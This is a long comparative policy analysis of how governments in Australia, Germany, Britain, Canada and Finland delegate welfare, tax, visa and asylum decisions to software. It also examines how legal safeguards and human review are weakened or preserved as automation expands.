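Two parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026, according to the employment department (DEWR). The government can again suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work, and cancel payments to people who do not re-engage within four weeks of being told how. The department has corrected how the system counts those four weeks, improved its notices and given people five business days to respond before a suspension. Companies must also declare that they are satisfied someone refused work before they suspend that person's payments.

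The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) objects that the resumed cancellations can still happen without human oversight. They also affect far more people than the cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful. In one year before the pause, the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the same rules, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026).

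The cancellations for persistent failures remain on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Duggan, expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027 and said the government had committed to human involvement in key parts of the process. If officials start deciding whether to cancel each payment, that would be a move down the scale. So far the cancellations have only been paused, and the more heavily used power has resumed before them.

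### The general law that Australia still lacks

In July 2023 the Royal Commission called for legal reform to create a consistent framework for automation in government services. The government agreed to consider it, according to Brookes' *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. It held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, but in August 2025 the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) still said the department was "considering" the framework. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

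Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would bar the automation of discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. It would also require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected. The bill has not become law.

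The OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts federal legislation, says that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. Social security law already provides that authority by letting the employment department's secretary use computer programs to make decisions and treating the results as the secretary's own. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also disclose their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making* explains. Disclosure may help people find out that a program was involved, but it does not give them an official to review the case.

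Waiting for the general law has also delayed a narrower safeguard. The same 2022 act that changed "must" to "may" required the employment department's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework for job seekers, including protections for natural justice and freedom from bias. The department had a draft, but after the Royal Commission it postponed the framework so that it would fit the government-wide rules. It consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October.

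## Germany: from automatic tax assessments to AI in migration offices

Germany has had a general law on automated decisions since 2017, as a by-product of a tax reform, while Australia is still working on one. In July 2026 the German cabinet adopted a bill to bring AI into asylum, visa and residence procedures. Parliament tends to authorise such steps by statute, so the statutes and the government's reasons for them are good evidence of whether one step prepared the next.

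### Exceptions written for old computers

German agencies first automated routine work in the 1960s, in finance, social benefits and the management of public employees. Legal scholars had been calling for rules since the 1950s, according to *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026). The general Administrative Procedure Act came only in 1976, when automation was already well established.

The 1976 act assumed that officials would decide with a computer's help. An agency that used automatic devices could skip the hearing it would otherwise owe the person. It could also leave out the reasons for its decision if the circumstances did not call for them, presumably because the machines of the time could print thousands of notices but not individual reasons for each one.

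Both exceptions are still in the act, although software can now easily produce individual reasons. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer want parliament to revise the exception for hearings, and they cite a legal commentary that calls the exception for reasons "dead law". This fits the ratchet hypothesis in a small way, because parliament gave up a safeguard over a technical limit and did not restore it once the limit had gone. But if lawyers regard the exception for reasons as dead, authorities may be giving reasons again in practice, even though the exception remains in the act.

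### How a tax return gets through without an official

The 2016 law on modernising tax procedure added section 155(4) to the Fiscal Code, which lets tax offices issue, correct or cancel an assessment entirely by machine, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The assessment is based on the information the office holds and the taxpayer's statements. Because it can require the taxpayer to pay money, this is rung 5 on the five-rung scale.

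By the time an employee files her tax return online, her employer and health insurer have sent their figures to the tax office. The software compares her figures with theirs, calculates the tax and runs the return through a risk filter. It then issues the assessment, unless the filter flags something for an official to examine.

Section 88(5) of the code sets minimum requirements for the filter:

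- It must select enough returns at random for officials to check in full.
- Officials must examine whatever it flags.
- Officials must be able to pull out cases themselves.
- The authorities must regularly review whether it does its job.

The employee can also bring in an official herself. The return has a field for anything she thinks needs explaining, and an entry there counts as a reason for a person to handle the case. But she cannot find out how the filter works, because the authorities may not publish details that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation.

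Under Section 88(5), the authorities must also consider economy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a certain kind of doubtful deduction costs €20 in staff time, and that such deductions cost the state €8 on average. Letting them through then makes financial sense. But a filter built only to protect revenue would also never flag an employee who forgets a deduction and overpays by €800, because correcting that mistake costs the state money. The code does not allow such a filter, because the filter must serve lawful assessment, and taking too much tax is unlawful. Still, the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how the authorities weigh economy against lawful assessment.

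The random checks matter most for the ratchet hypothesis. Zouridis and colleagues pointed out that software increasingly picks which cases officials see. Officials who also receive random returns can discover what the filter misses, and they stay in practice at checking a whole return. A government that wanted to move work back to officials would still have people who could do it. The benefit depends on the size of the sample, and the code requires only a "sufficient" number.

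The code also sets no target for the share of returns that should be processed without an official. That share depends on how the authorities set the filter, so they could delegate considerably more by raising a threshold, without asking parliament again.

### What section 35a allows

Germany has three codes of administrative procedure: one for tax, one for social benefits and one for most other matters. The finance and social affairs ministries insisted on keeping their own codes when officials were drafting the general act, but legislators try to keep all three parallel. When parliament allowed automatic tax assessments, it added matching provisions to the other two codes, including Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, it did this to keep the codes uniform, not to build on a successful trial, since the tax offices had no experience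 with the new provision yet.

Parliament made the general rule, section 35a, much stricter than the tax rule. An agency may issue a decision fully automatically only if a legal provision permits it for that type of decision and the official would have neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (room to judge whether a vague legal term applies). Legislators may have wanted to limit full automation to cases that computers can handle easily and courts can review in full. The social benefits code is looser. Like the tax code, it allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and it does not expressly rule out automating discretionary decisions.

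Section 35a's ban on fully automating discretionary decisions protects discretion only as long as parliament wants to keep it. An agency that wants to fully automate a procedure now has a reason to ask for a statute that removes the discretion, as happened with Dutch student grants.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer still describe both conditions as current law in 2026. Some states have pushed digital government further. Bavaria, for example, made digital procedures the standard in 2022. But this does not loosen section 35a, because an official can still handle an application submitted digitally.

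Agencies across the administration have made little use of the full automation that the law allows, partly because the law is restrictive. Many Germans distrust the state with their personal information, and public servants have been reluctant to digitalise. One estimate suggests that administrative costs would fall by 47% to 60% if agencies shared data so that people had to supply it only once, yet Germany has tested this only sporadically. This suggests that promised savings alone are not enough to drive delegation forward.

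Like Article 22 of the GDPR, though, section 35a covers only full automation. German law does little to restrict software that assists an official, despite the risk of automation bias. The migration bill concerns this kind of software.

### Three new powers for migration offices

The cabinet adopted the bill on 29 July 2026. It would apply to the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), which decides asylum claims, and to local immigration offices, consulates and, for some tasks, the police.

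Under the first new power, these authorities could use personal data from asylum and residence cases to train and test AI systems, including products they buy from outside suppliers. Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung) writes in the explanatory notes to its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) that a system should learn when to grant or refuse asylum, which statements meet the conditions and how to check the evidence for them. The data could include religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, subject to safeguards.

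The second power is "procedural monitoring", in which software searches completed cases for patterns. It might find that offices refuse people with certain characteristics unusually often, or that people with certain names typically come from a certain region.

The third lets software compare an applicant's statements with public information on the internet if there are concrete grounds for doubting them. For example, if a man says he taught at a school and submits a certificate with an unfamiliar stamp, that could justify an automated search for him and the school. The search could cover social media and sites that require registration or payment, but not private messages or posts for a limited circle. An official would have to assess the results.

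The government insists that officials would remain fully responsible for every decision. That puts the systems somewhere on rungs 1 to 3, but the bill does not specify which rung because it is deliberately technology-neutral. It would cover both a tool that summarises a file and one that recommends a refusal.

The powers could also reinforce one another. The Bundesregierung wants the findings from monitoring to influence how closely officials examine future applications. British and Canadian visa offices have also used software for this. The Bundesregierung's grounds for doubt include knowledge from past cases that certain documents or statements from a particular place have often proved false. Monitoring could therefore make officials doubt certificates from one town, and that doubt could justify an internet search about the teacher. Another ground for doubt is a dialect that does not match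 the claimed region of origin. *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (Köver and Biselli, 2026) points out that the BAMF has used software to recognise dialects since 2017, so the output of that software could conceivably lead to a search as well.

Like the tax filter, monitoring determines which files officials examine most closely. But the bill does not require random checks, so it has no built-in way to discover what officials miss in the files they examine lightly. Unlike with automatic tax assessments, an official would still handle every application.

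The bill forbids the authorities to use monitoring results for profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates a person's characteristics. This may be because of the EU's AI Act, which generally treats AI that helps examine asylum, visa and residence applications as high-risk but exempts some systems that only detect patterns in past decisions, unless they profile people. The government describes monitoring in almost the same words as that exemption. No software profiles anyone if officials merely read a guideline about suspicious certificates, but software that applies the guideline to each new file probably does. It is hard to see how the government will maintain this distinction once the findings determine how closely officials examine each case.

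### "Alternatives: none"

The government gives three reasons for the bill: applications have been rising for years, there are too few staff to process them in reasonable time, and offices apply complicated rules inconsistently. The cover sheet lists "none" under "alternatives". In the notes, the government rules out hiring because of the budget and the shortage of skilled workers. It still plans to simplify residence law, but argues that this would not be enough on its own.

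Migration offices are understaffed. Priebe and Känner (2026), in *Lieber schlecht als recht*, criticise the bill but accept that the offices lack resources. Long procedures also burden applicants, and more consistent decisions would help those whose chances now depend on which office gets their file.

The claim about rising applications is weaker. *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns* (Welfens, Flesch and Quante, 2026) reports that first-time asylum applications fell from about 330,000 in 2023 to roughly 130,000 in 2025. This drop does not refute the government, because the bill also covers visas and residence permits, and offices may still have a backlog from busier years. But the government's general reasons for the bill contain no figures, so readers cannot tell which applications are rising.

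As drafted, the bill also has no expiry date, so the powers would continue until parliament repealed them. The government would evaluate the systems at least every five years once they are running, with efficiency gains among the criteria. If the workload makes the powers necessary, one might expect them to lapse, or at least to need renewal, when the workload falls.

The government calls the software indispensable, but estimates its cost to the administration at zero because no authority would have to use it. It therefore assumes adoption when counting the benefits but not when counting the costs. Welfens and colleagues report that the German Association for Data Protection objects that AI will first require more staff, training and technical infrastructure. Since the government has ruled out hiring more staff, this objection challenges its central argument.

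In the notes, the federal government also briefly addresses the necessity stage of the proportionality test. It concedes that training on heavily altered data would be less intrusive than using real data, but argues that this may produce unreliable tools, in which case the altered data would not be equally suitable. Names, for example, can indicate a person's region, social background or religion, which officials may need to know to judge whether an account is plausible. The argument is serious, but the government cites no test showing that removing names leads to more wrong decisions.

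The government openly acknowledges the function creep. It writes that authorities collected the data to decide individual cases, and that training a system on them is a new purpose that needs its own legal basis. The bill excludes from training any data that migration offices received from welfare agencies, because the social code already forbids using those data for another purpose.

### What a model would learn from old decisions

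The Bundestag's interior committee heard experts on 23 November. Joscha Rasch of Hesse's interior ministry said training AI on existing personal data was fundamental to faster procedures and more uniform decisions. Local authority associations also expected relief, but wanted shared applications and clear responsibilities.

Yana Gospodinova of the welfare organisation Caritas warned that an AI trained mainly on old decisions could reproduce old mistakes. MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports figures that suggest how many mistakes there might be. In the first half of 2026, 5,338 people received protection after the BAMF had initially refused them asylum, 3,529 of them by court order and 1,809 because the BAMF changed its own decision.

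These figures are not an error rate, and in some cases the law or the situation in the country of origin may have changed after the refusal. Developers could train the system on the corrected outcomes, which would help with the 5,338 but not with people who were wrongly refused and never went to court, because their files still look like correct refusals. Caritas therefore objects to judging a system by how often its output matches past decisions.

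Poor data could cause further errors. The Association for Data Protection notes that the Central Register of Foreign Nationals, which Heinz Huber challenged in court, is known to be inaccurate, and that the AI would probably learn from largely the same sources.

The bill requires authorities to ensure that they neither develop nor use discriminatory algorithms. Nicolaus (2026) reports in *KI in Asylverfahren* that Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights objected that the bill does not specify how to measure discrimination, how to test for it or who should do so. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check shows that this gap matters in practice, because a ban on discrimination means little until someone chooses how to measure it. The Association for Data Protection has proposed mandatory audits by independent outsiders.

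Two further objections are technical. Alexander Steen, a computer scientist at the University of Greifswald, told the committee that researchers have recovered names and other personal information from trained language models. The bill requires training data to be deleted once they are no longer needed, but this may not delete what the model has retained. Steen also warned that a search query can itself reveal sensitive information. An automated search for an applicant's name and political party gives the search provider information that could endanger the applicant, even if nobody in the German administration leaks anything.

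Franziska Görlitz of the Society for Civil Rights called the blanket use of data disproportionate and pointed out that the authorities already hold large amounts of biometric data and information from applicants' phones. A court that followed the doctrine of cumulative interference would have to consider the new powers together with this existing data collection. Görlitz also wants applicants to know when AI was used in their case, because otherwise neither they nor the courts may notice an error. More than 30 organisations made a similar demand in an appeal and argued that the bill violates fundamental rights and European law.

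Critics had little time to influence the first draft. AWO (2026), a workers' welfare association, received it on 25 June and dated its response 2 July. It asked for an independent commission to examine whether using AI in these procedures is compatible with the rule of law before anyone builds a system. In its notes to the bill, the government says it did not need to involve interest groups because the law has no effect outside the administration. This is an odd claim, since the law lets officials search the internet for information about applicants.

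The ministries had hoped the Bundestag would pass the bill before the 2026 summer break, but it was still debating the bill on 26 November, three days after the hearing.

### Precedent or fresh argument

The permission for automatic tax assessments clearly led to the permission in the general act in 2016, although parliament attached stricter conditions to the latter. The migration bill has no such link to the tax law. The general part of the government's reasons mentions neither automatic tax assessments nor section 35a. Mentioning them was not legally necessary, because officials would still sign the decisions. The government instead justifies the bill on grounds of workload and quality.

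The bill's real predecessors are in migration and policing. The Foreign Office and the interior ministry set out the plan in an October 2025 paper on AI in visa procedures. In it, the Foreign Office proposed wording the law broadly enough to let the BAMF and the immigration offices use AI from the start as well, which extended the plan from visas to asylum (Auswärtiges Amt 2025). The Asylum Act already allows internet searches to establish an applicant's identity, and the bill would add a power to check the applicant's statements. On 9 July 2026, less than three weeks before the cabinet adopted the bill, the Bundestag passed another act on digitalising the migration administration. Welfens and colleagues report an analysis by the news site netzpolitik.org, which found that the bill's passages on data analysis closely resemble a police law in Hesse that is under constitutional review.

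The German case therefore partly supports the first half of the ratchet hypothesis. Steps did build on earlier ones, but mostly within the same field, and allowing automated tax assessments did not make asylum decisions easier to automate. The second half is harder to judge because no one has seriously tried to repeal either the tax provision or section 35a.

Section 35a would become relevant if a later government wanted software to grant residence permits in clear cases without an official. Parliament would have to pass a provision allowing this and confine it to decisions without discretion. By then, the migration offices might already have a working system that had learned from years of cases when to grant a permit, which would make the change much easier to argue for than it is today.

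## Britain and Canada: from sorting visa files to summarising asylum interviews

Germany's migration offices are still waiting for their AI law, but Britain has used software to sort visa applications since 2015 and Canada since 2018. Britain now also uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. Officers still make the refusals in all these procedures, so the software's influence on decisions depends largely on how it changes what officers read and how long they spend on it.

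### Green, amber and red

In the year to March 2016, the Home Office processed about 2.9 million applications to enter the UK, most of them for visits. It had been moving these decisions from local visa sections to a few large centres, where fewer officers knew the countries the applications came from. In 2015 it began introducing a "streaming tool", which used yes/no questions about each applicant to rate the application green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk. Nationality was one factor in the rating. Staff regularly updated the tool with data on past abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas. In its business plan, the department said the tool would support "cost-reduction".

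An officer decided every case, but the colour affected how much time the officer had. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), by the then chief inspector of borders and immigration, gives figures for visit visas at the Croydon centre in January and February 2017. The last column below assumes a seven-hour working day.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Daily target per officer | Minutes per file |
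|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 | 5.6 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 | 12 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 | 16.8 |

The refusal rates could mean that the tool predicted risk well or that officers followed its ratings, and the figures do not show which. The colours were a poor guide to the outcome of settlement applications, as Croydon approved 72% of those rated red but only 62.5% of those rated amber.

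Bolt worried that the tool's colour ratings could in practice decide applications. Managers had to check every decision to refuse a green application or approve a red one. There were more than 3,600 such decisions in two months, and Croydon had five managers. Decisions that matched the rating faced only general quality reviews. When inspectors disputed individual decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating to defend them. Bolt recommended that the checks take account of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The Home Office rejected that part because it did not agree that streaming determined the final decision.

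### Fifteen months of sorting by hand

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, asked for a judicial review of the tool, arguing that it discriminated unlawfully and was irrational (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020). They also objected to feedback loops. Suppose 4% of applicants from each of two countries send false documents. Officers check the red files from one country thoroughly and find every forgery, but catch only half of those in the green files from the other. The records then show 4% for the first country and 2% for the second, so updating the tool with them would seem to confirm its original ratings.

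The Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", Palmiotto reports. The department gave up the case before a court heard it. In a letter of 3 August 2020, quoted by Statewatch, it promised to stop using the tool while it redesigned the process and assessed the effects on equality and data protection. It told the BBC that it did not accept Foxglove's description of the system as "speedy boarding for white people". No judge ruled on whether the time saved could justify how the tool treated nationality.

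For a while, officials did the sorting themselves. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes what they looked for:

- travel to Britain, Ireland or certain European countries in the last five years, or residence in one of those European countries
- a trip costing no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income
- two years of employment, for the applicant or whoever was paying
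- a planned stay of less than a month

Applications that met three of these conditions went to a junior decision-maker as "non-complex", and a more senior officer handled the rest. This was a real step down from rung 2 of the five-rung scale, and it was easy to take because the pandemic had sharply reduced travel.

It lasted about fifteen months, until the Home Office again began using a list of nationalities that could face closer examination at the end of October 2021. In November it introduced a database that automated much of the sorting. As travel resumed, demand in some markets was up to 700% above forecast, which would have made manual sorting hard to sustain. Kapadia, who works at a law firm, writes that the Home Office had promised to keep nationality out of any replacement. The sentences Statewatch quotes from the August letter promise a redesign but do not mention nationality.

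The new system, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), was still an improvement in several ways. It rates applications by complexity and has no red category. Neal, Bolt's successor as inspector, found that none of its 41 profiles for sending files to senior officers relied on nationality alone, and that staff had assessed each profile's effect on equality. Officers told inspectors that they ignored the routing, and in 81 of 100 sampled cases inspectors were completely satisfied that it had not influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had noted the routing as a consideration, but staff explained that this was standard wording. One manager recalled that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", which is close to what Bolt had feared and the department had denied.

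The nationality list still risks creating a feedback loop. Countries join it based partly on how many of their citizens claim asylum in Britain and partly on how often officers refuse their citizens' applications on certain grounds. Officers look harder at applicants from listed countries, so they may find more reasons to refuse them, and those refusals can help keep the country on the list. One profile covered people of one nationality who applied at a particular centre for a six-month visa, because about 6% of those who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Inspectors also learned that one centre referred every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, which the written policy did not require.

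The Home Office has since extended CARS to student visas, from August 2023 (*Complexity application routing solution*, 2023), and to family reunion for refugees' relatives, from April 2025 (*Complexity application routing solution*, 2025). When Neal inspected the visitor version, its policy still called it "interim". Malhotra, a minister, said in answer to a parliamentary question that neither CARS nor the streaming tool used AI (*Visas*, 2024).

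### Deciding whom to pursue

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends what immigration enforcement staff should do next in individual cases, including those of people the government may want to remove. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 showed that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted it. The department described IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool and said staff reviewed every recommendation.

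Formally, that leaves the decision with a person (rung 3). But disagreeing takes more work, so a busy official has a reason to agree even though the tool has no authority over her. Going against the software also made more work at Croydon, although there it fell on managers. Requiring officials to give a short reason whether they agree or disagree would remove this bias, but would also use up some of the time IPIC saves.

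According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, the tools the Home Office is using or testing include software that helps prioritise asylum claims. A claimant may never learn that such a tool moved her down the queue, and while she waits, she has no refusal to appeal.

### Twenty-three minutes per interview

In 2024 the Home Office tested two tools for asylum caseworkers. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the country of origin by finding and summarising the department's policy notes. Both use OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The tools are on rung 1, the lowest.

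The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had the tools with others who did not. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. The search tool saved another 37 minutes per case. Reviewers found a sample of decisions about equally sound in both groups.

However, specialists had read every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not show what happens when a caseworker relies on a bad summary. The 23 minutes are based on times the caseworkers reported themselves, and do not include the specialists' time. Only 26 of 60 people answered the evaluation's survey about the summaries, and about six of them (23%) were not fully confident in what they had read. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were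 small and recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout.

All asylum caseworkers received the search tool in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. The specialists no longer read every summary. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203, of which 45 (22%) failed. They gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 of these (15% of the whole sample) failed. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's estimate that the sample covered about 0.3% of the cases processed in those months.

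It is unclear how the specialists tested the summaries, so the higher failure rate does not prove that the tool has become worse. But even at an unchanged rate, more faulty summaries would now reach caseworkers. Out of 1,000 summaries, specialists would have removed about 90 faulty ones in the pilot, while nearly all of those 90 would reach a caseworker in live use. The department reported savings from a process with a full human check, then largely dropped the check when it expanded the tool.

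The remaining checks may also miss summaries that leave out important facts. Illingworth (2026) explains in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that a summary fails if it does not help the caseworker get an overview or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on this measure does not make it fail. Suppose a man tells his interviewer that soldiers arrested his brother and came back a week later to look for him. A summary that mentions only the arrest contains no false statement, but it omits his main reason for fearing return. He could correct the transcript, but nobody would tell him that a summary exists.

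A caseworker who reads the whole transcript could still notice the omission. The responsible minister, Norris (2026), told Parliament in *Asylum* that caseworkers cannot use the summarising tool to decide a claim, and ministers say caseworkers still read every document. But Alsherif and Deen (2026) found in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to check the tools' output against the original. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. This slightly overstates the case, because people read faster when they already know the outline, and some users in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher. The evaluation does not report how much of each transcript they read, which would have helped settle the question.

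So far the minutes saved have not led to faster decisions overall. Open Rights Group calculated that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. Changes in staffing or in the mix of cases could explain this, so the figures do not show that the tools slowed the system down. But they also do not support the government's main argument for the tools, which is that they save time.

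In March 2026 a legal opinion for Open Rights Group concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools was probably unlawful, partly because the department had not followed the government's AI Playbook and applicants could not correct the summaries. The group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, wants the government to suspend both tools. The borders inspectorate has asked the group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, but both tools remain in use.

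Asylum offices could use AI to improve decisions rather than to save time. Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) suggests using it to look for translation errors, or to alert an officer whose run of refusals differs greatly from the usual pattern. These uses would probably create more work for caseworkers, at least at first, so an office that judges tools by the time they save has little reason to start with them.

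### Britain's new rule on automated decisions

While the Home Office was preparing to expand the summaries, Parliament relaxed the law on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, replaced the British version of Article 22 of the GDPR, which had generally banned such decisions when their effects were serious. Organisations can now make them on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity, religion or political opinions.

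Ministers told Parliament that the old rule was so complicated and unclear that organisations hesitated to automate decisions even where this would be useful. They expected the change to help the economy and public services. The government also promoted the bill as a whole with estimates that it would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years and save 1.5 million hours of police time a year. Neither figure came mainly from automated decisions. The police hours would come from removing another safeguard, the requirement that officers record why they looked up someone's data. Critics such as Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, objected that Parliament was weakening people's protection just as more organisations were automating decisions.

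For ordinary data, the Act moves human review from before the decision to after it, and limits it to people who ask. If a council's software refused the housing claimant, an official would look at her case only if she objected. This is cheaper for the council because most people do not object, including some who would have won.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. These regulations need Parliament's approval but not a new Act, so the government can widen or narrow the rule quite easily.

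The effect on immigration will probably be uneven. Asylum files almost always contain sensitive data, so the old restrictions still apply to them. A simple visitor visa application may contain none, because nationality alone is not sensitive data under this law. If a future government wanted software to refuse such applications, data protection law would no longer be much of an obstacle.

### Canada's visitor visas

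Canada has ruled out automated refusals in its visa sorting system from the start. In 2018 its immigration department, IRCC, started two pilots for online visitor visa applications from China and India. It built the system from patterns in past decisions and from rules that experienced officers helped write.

The system sorts applications by how straightforward they look. For the simplest ones, it approves eligibility, which mainly means accepting that the applicant is a genuine visitor who will leave on time. An officer then checks for reasons to keep the person out, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. For all other applications, an officer also assesses eligibility. The system cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal. This brings it close to rung 4, although an officer still has to complete even the favourable cases.

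In January 2022 the department extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. It pointed to growing numbers of applications and reported that officers could assess routine files 87% faster. It has also used similar models for other groups, including people applying to stay with a spouse in Canada. The pilots clearly prepared for this expansion, as the ratchet hypothesis would predict. But the department did not extend the system to refusals, so a system can cover more applicants without gaining more power over each case.

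### How the Federal Court looks at software

Applicants who challenge a refusal in Canada's Federal Court have mostly complained about a simpler tool called Chinook. It displays data from many applications in a spreadsheet so that officers can work through them quickly, and it offers standard wording for refusals. The department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions.

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian who had applied for a work permit argued that the refusal was unfair because Chinook had played a part in it. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had helped to assemble the information, although the department does not consider Chinook to be AI. But he found that an officer had made the decision, and held that, with or without AI, the court had to judge whether the procedure was fair and the result reasonable. He dismissed the case.

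An advantage of this approach is that applicants do not need to understand the software to win, since an unreasonable refusal is unlawful whatever tools the officer used. In *Patel v Canada* (2020), the court accepted that visa officers may keep their reasons short given how many cases they have to decide, but it set aside the refusal of a student's application because the officer had not responded properly to the evidence.

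This approach has the same weakness that critics see in proportionality review. A judge who looks at one refusal would not notice if software sent most applicants from one country to the slow pile. The approach also does not help people who get their visa but wait much longer than others. The court in *Haghshenas* did not test the sorting system, because the dispute was about Chinook.

### The files that are left over

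Canada's design prevents software from refusing an applicant before an officer has considered the case. Whether the design also protects applicants the software does not approve depends on how officers handle their files.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for visitor visas and 800 of them qualify. Without software, officers wrongly refuse 5% of those 800, which is 40 people. Now suppose software correctly approves 600 applicants and leaves the rest to officers. The remaining 400 files contain 200 people who qualify and 200 who do not, so an officer who used to refuse about one applicant in five should now refuse about half. She may come to expect problems and read an unclear bank statement less generously. If she wrongly refuses 10% of the 200 who qualify, total wrong refusals fall from 40 to 20, even though qualified applicants whose files still go to an officer are twice as likely to be refused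 as before.

Officers probably made most of their mistakes on unusual files before the software arrived, in which case the approvals prevent fewer mistakes than this suggests. A system that learned from past approvals will also recognise the kinds of applicants officers used to approve, so people from countries with few past approvals are more likely to be left in the smaller pile.

The British evidence suggests that officers treat files differently when they can see a rating and disagreeing with it attracts attention, as under the streaming tool. CARS, which attaches less of a judgement to each file, seems to have influenced decisions less. Delays are better documented than effects on decisions. Of the visit visa applications received on 1 November 2022, the Home Office decided 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days but only 50% of the complex ones. Neal points out that both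 groups had paid the same fee, although some of the difference is unavoidable because complex files take longer to assess.

An immigration department could test whether officers become more suspicious by adding some files that the software would have approved to the officers' pile, unmarked, as the German tax authorities do with random returns. If officers refused many of these files, either the software was too generous or the officers had become too strict from working through that pile. The department could find out which by having a second group of officers assess the same files in an ordinary mix.

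How the department uses the time it saves also matters. At Croydon's old targets, the 600 easy files would have taken eight officer-days and the other 400 would have taken sixteen. If all the officers stay, they can spend about 25 minutes on each remaining file instead of 17, and may well catch more of their own mistakes. If the department cuts a third of the staff, the remaining applicants get the same 17 minutes, from officers who now see mostly difficult or doubtful cases.

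## Finland, Poland and South Africa: where widening was stopped or limited

Canada's immigration department itself decided that its software would not refuse applications. A parliamentary committee in Finland, a constitutional court in Poland and a High Court judge in South Africa tried to set limits from outside the agency. None of them objected to efficiency as such.

### Finland: a committee objects to going step by step

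In 2018 the Finnish government proposed to let software decide some immigration cases from start to finish. The bill lapsed before an election, and the government introduced a revised version in 2019. Under this version, the Finnish Immigration Service could automate any decision that did not require hearing the applicant first. Most of these would be approvals, such as grants of citizenship, which puts the proposal on rung 4 of the five-rung scale. The agency would have to publish the algorithm, and its director general would be legally responsible for every automated decision.

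The Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) of Finland's parliament checks whether bills fit the constitution. If it finds a conflict, parliament must remove it before it can pass the bill as an ordinary law. In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019), the committee did not object to the aims of automation, but it pointed out that Finnish law puts good administration and legal protection ahead of administrative performance, even when an agency makes decisions in bulk. It concluded that automation does not suit decisions that require wide discretion.

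The committee found the bill too vague about which cases the software could decide. It wanted parliament either to allow only approvals that affect nobody else, or to list the situations in which an official has nothing to weigh up.

The committee also objected to the rule on responsibility. Under the Finnish constitution, officials answer personally for the legality of what they do in office, and they can face punishment or claims for damages. The committee called it artificial to put this responsibility on a director general who runs the whole agency and has no direct control over individual decisions. The rule also implied that nobody else could be liable.

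These objections had little to do with proportionality, since it is hard to see how many saved hours would make up for having nobody accountable for a decision.

The committee said the clearest solution was to delete the section. It also told the government to stop proposing automation one field at a time until the need for a general law had been examined.

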